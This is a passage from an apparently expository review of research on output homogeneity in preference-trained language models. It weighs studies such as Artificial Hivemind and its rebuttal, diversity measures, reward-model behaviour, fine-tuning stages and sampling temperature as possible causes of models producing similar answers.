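| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five jokes at once. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) separately tested verbalized sampling on simple questions with many correct answers, and found that it did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 87.2 per cent with probabilities and 92.8 per cent without.

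In the creative-writing tests, asking for several answers with the basic version of the method also lowered quality, though less for larger models. Two more elaborate versions avoided the drop and improved quality in the larger models.

The method's success shows that the trained models can still produce varied text, but not that a preference for familiar text caused the sameness. The same prompt should help regardless of why one answer came to dominate.

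### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were within and between models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them for the main test. The 25 models each answered every request 50 times at temperature 1, with the least likely words excluded at each step. In 79 per cent of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

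Some answers matched word for word. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues described a second, smaller group of answers that compared it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. Two answers to the same request can have a cosine above 0.8 even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and often a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median cosine was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the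 sameness. Neither study measured how similar 50 people's answers would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, and the rest included many rarer comparisons. In a set of answers from the original researchers, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they object to describing them as two clusters and to the choice of topic. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

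### What the newer models share

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures instead of one. They sampled 30 answers to each of 279 requests from 18 models, most of them from five open model families with releases between 2024 and 2026. For each measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers from different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between random answers to any requests ($D_{\text{random}}$). They then combined these into a score:

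$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

The score is 1 if different models' answers are as close as one model's own, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. Four of the measures show how much it varies:

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
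| BLEU distance | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Much of the embedding similarity that makes the models look almost interchangeable comes from shared topic, since random pairs of answers mostly respond to different requests. Answers from different models were about 74 per cent further apart than answers from the same model. The models also differed considerably in wording, and each had its own typical openings and layout. The "Certainly!" and "Sure!" that Chang and colleagues found after training Qwen are openings of this kind.

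Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. It had no significant correlation with the ratings of form. A study that relies on whole-text embeddings can therefore overstate how alike two answers seem to a reader, for the same reason that such embeddings make a coarse reward.

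Across releases from 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Qiu and colleagues note that another 2026 study, by Patel and colleagues, found that models became more alike over time, but that study used embedding distance. These results provide little evidence about the strongest models, since the three that Qiu and colleagues added from outside the five families were GPT-5.4-Nano, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all from their developers' lighter lines.

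### Reward models and equally good answers

If a reward model gave equally good answers equal scores, it would not favour any of them. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The scores from six leading reward models correlated less well with the average human rating when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed.

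They conclude that reward models handle such answers badly, but the correlation would drop somewhat even with a good scorer. When answers differ little in quality, chance accounts for more of the variation in their ratings. Under standard assumptions, halving the spread of the human ratings lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.35, even though the scorer is just as accurate. A better test would measure how far apart a reward model scores answers that people rate equally, and whether it scores the more common answer higher. The pair test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to addressing the second question, but it used human ratings rather than a reward model's scores.

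### Average references and average raters

A similarity reward favours a compromise between references. A reward model can also favour a compromise, because it usually pools the judgements of many raters.

Suppose a third of raters like puns best, a third like satire and a third like slapstick, while everyone's second choice is a mild joke about the weather. Pun lovers will prefer a pun to the mild joke, but the other two thirds of raters will prefer the mild joke. It beats satire and slapstick by the same margin. A reward model trained on these comparisons will rank the mild joke first, although it is nobody's favourite.

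The mild joke is a compromise, like the fragment "i am going to the", but it is complete and people like it. Unigram F1 rewards fragments that raters would reject. This may be why preference training tends to make good answers alike, while overlap rewards can also make them ungrammatical.

A preference for familiar text can cause sameness even when raters agree. If everyone slightly prefers the familiar joke, separate reward models for the three groups would all favour it. Separate reward models would help with the compromise, however, just as scoring against the best-matching reference helps with a similarity reward.

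Sameness can also arise without bias. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that when the KL penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can make a model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even if the reward is accurate. That answer need not be a compromise or a familiar one.

### Other possible causes

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding diversity of poems at successive training stages of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published the intermediate versions. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With direct prompts, this fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8 per cent after direct preference optimisation. Each stage roughly halved the diversity, so preference training can explain only part of the loss.

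Some of the base model's variety was probably noise, as it was with Wang and Chan's likelihood-trained captioner. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore measures variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Qiu and colleagues cite it as evidence that overall diversity can fall without the good answers becoming less varied.

In theory, supervised fine-tuning should reproduce the variety of its examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Some models were more varied than their target and others less, and fine-tuning could bring both closer to it. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the method. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, tested instruction-following models whose fine-tuning examples all came from one OpenAI model, so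 fine-tuning would have passed on that model's habits.

Chat templates, the fixed markers around the user's and the assistant's turns, may also contribute to sameness. Zhang and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for the claim that rigid templates restrict variety. A plausible reason is that the markers appear in every fine-tuning example, so the model learns to associate them with one style of answer.

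Shared training data could explain similarity between models. If two developers train on much the same web text, both base models will probably assign the highest probability to the river as a metaphor for time. Any process that increases the probability of the most likely output will then make the two models more alike. In the example of the three jokes, two models with the original probabilities would produce the same joke 38 per cent of the time, rising to 64 per cent after sharpening with $\gamma = 3$. Training one model on text generated by another would also make them more similar. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test them.

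Sameness may also come from the sampling temperature rather than the training. A temperature $T$ raises the probability of each possible next word to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For a one-word answer, $T = 0.5$ has the same effect as a familiarity bias with $\gamma = 2$, so the outputs alone can't show which one is the cause. Low temperature doesn't explain the main results of Kirk and Jiang, who both sampled at $T = 1$. Jiang and colleagues also tried $T = 2$ with a rule that removes very unlikely words, and 61.2 per cent of pairs still had a cosine above 0.8.

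### Training for variety

Several methods aim to preserve variety during preference training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) selects training answers that are good but rare. A method by Chung and colleagues gives unusual answers more weight in the objective. Creative preference optimisation (CRPO) rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) use reinforcement learning to optimise for variety and quality together.

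How much variety lowers quality depends on how good the additional answers are. Suppose a reward model scores five story ideas at 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.60. Always using the best one gives an average score of 0.80. Choosing equally among those above 0.75 gives 0.78, and choosing equally among all five gives 0.73. If the top three differ only because of noise in the reward model, readers lose nothing by seeing all of them. The fifth idea may well be worse, and a method that rewards rarity without a quality threshold would still promote it.

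A model can also easily produce rare replies that are unhelpful. Subtracting $\alpha \log p_0(y \mid x)$ from the reward would cancel the familiarity bias in the formula, but it closely resembles the penalty on probable replies that Li, Galley and colleagues tried in dialogue. That penalty led to ungrammatical text, and too large a correction would do the same here, because fluent sentences are more probable than broken ones.

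### Undisclosed training

Most developers of commercial models do not publish their fine-tuning examples, preference data, rewards or penalty weights. Someone who finds that a chatbot keeps naming characters Elara can't tell whether the name was common in its pretraining text, came from another model's stories, or was chosen slightly more often by raters. An application may also add hidden instructions or set its own temperature. So sameness in a released model is not evidence that its developer used a similarity reward.

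Models with published intermediate versions are more informative, because researchers can compare responses to the same prompts after each training stage. Qiu and colleagues did this for two training pipelines and found that each model's characteristic habits appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training strengthened some and weakened others. They also cite Karouzos and colleagues, who found that the stage where variety collapsed depended on the training data and the pipeline. The halving at each stage of Tulu 3 may therefore not hold for other models. Even with every stage published, a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the preferences from that of the optimiser. Separating them would take two runs from the same starting model, one with the original preference data and one with pairs chosen so that the familiar answer wins only half the time.
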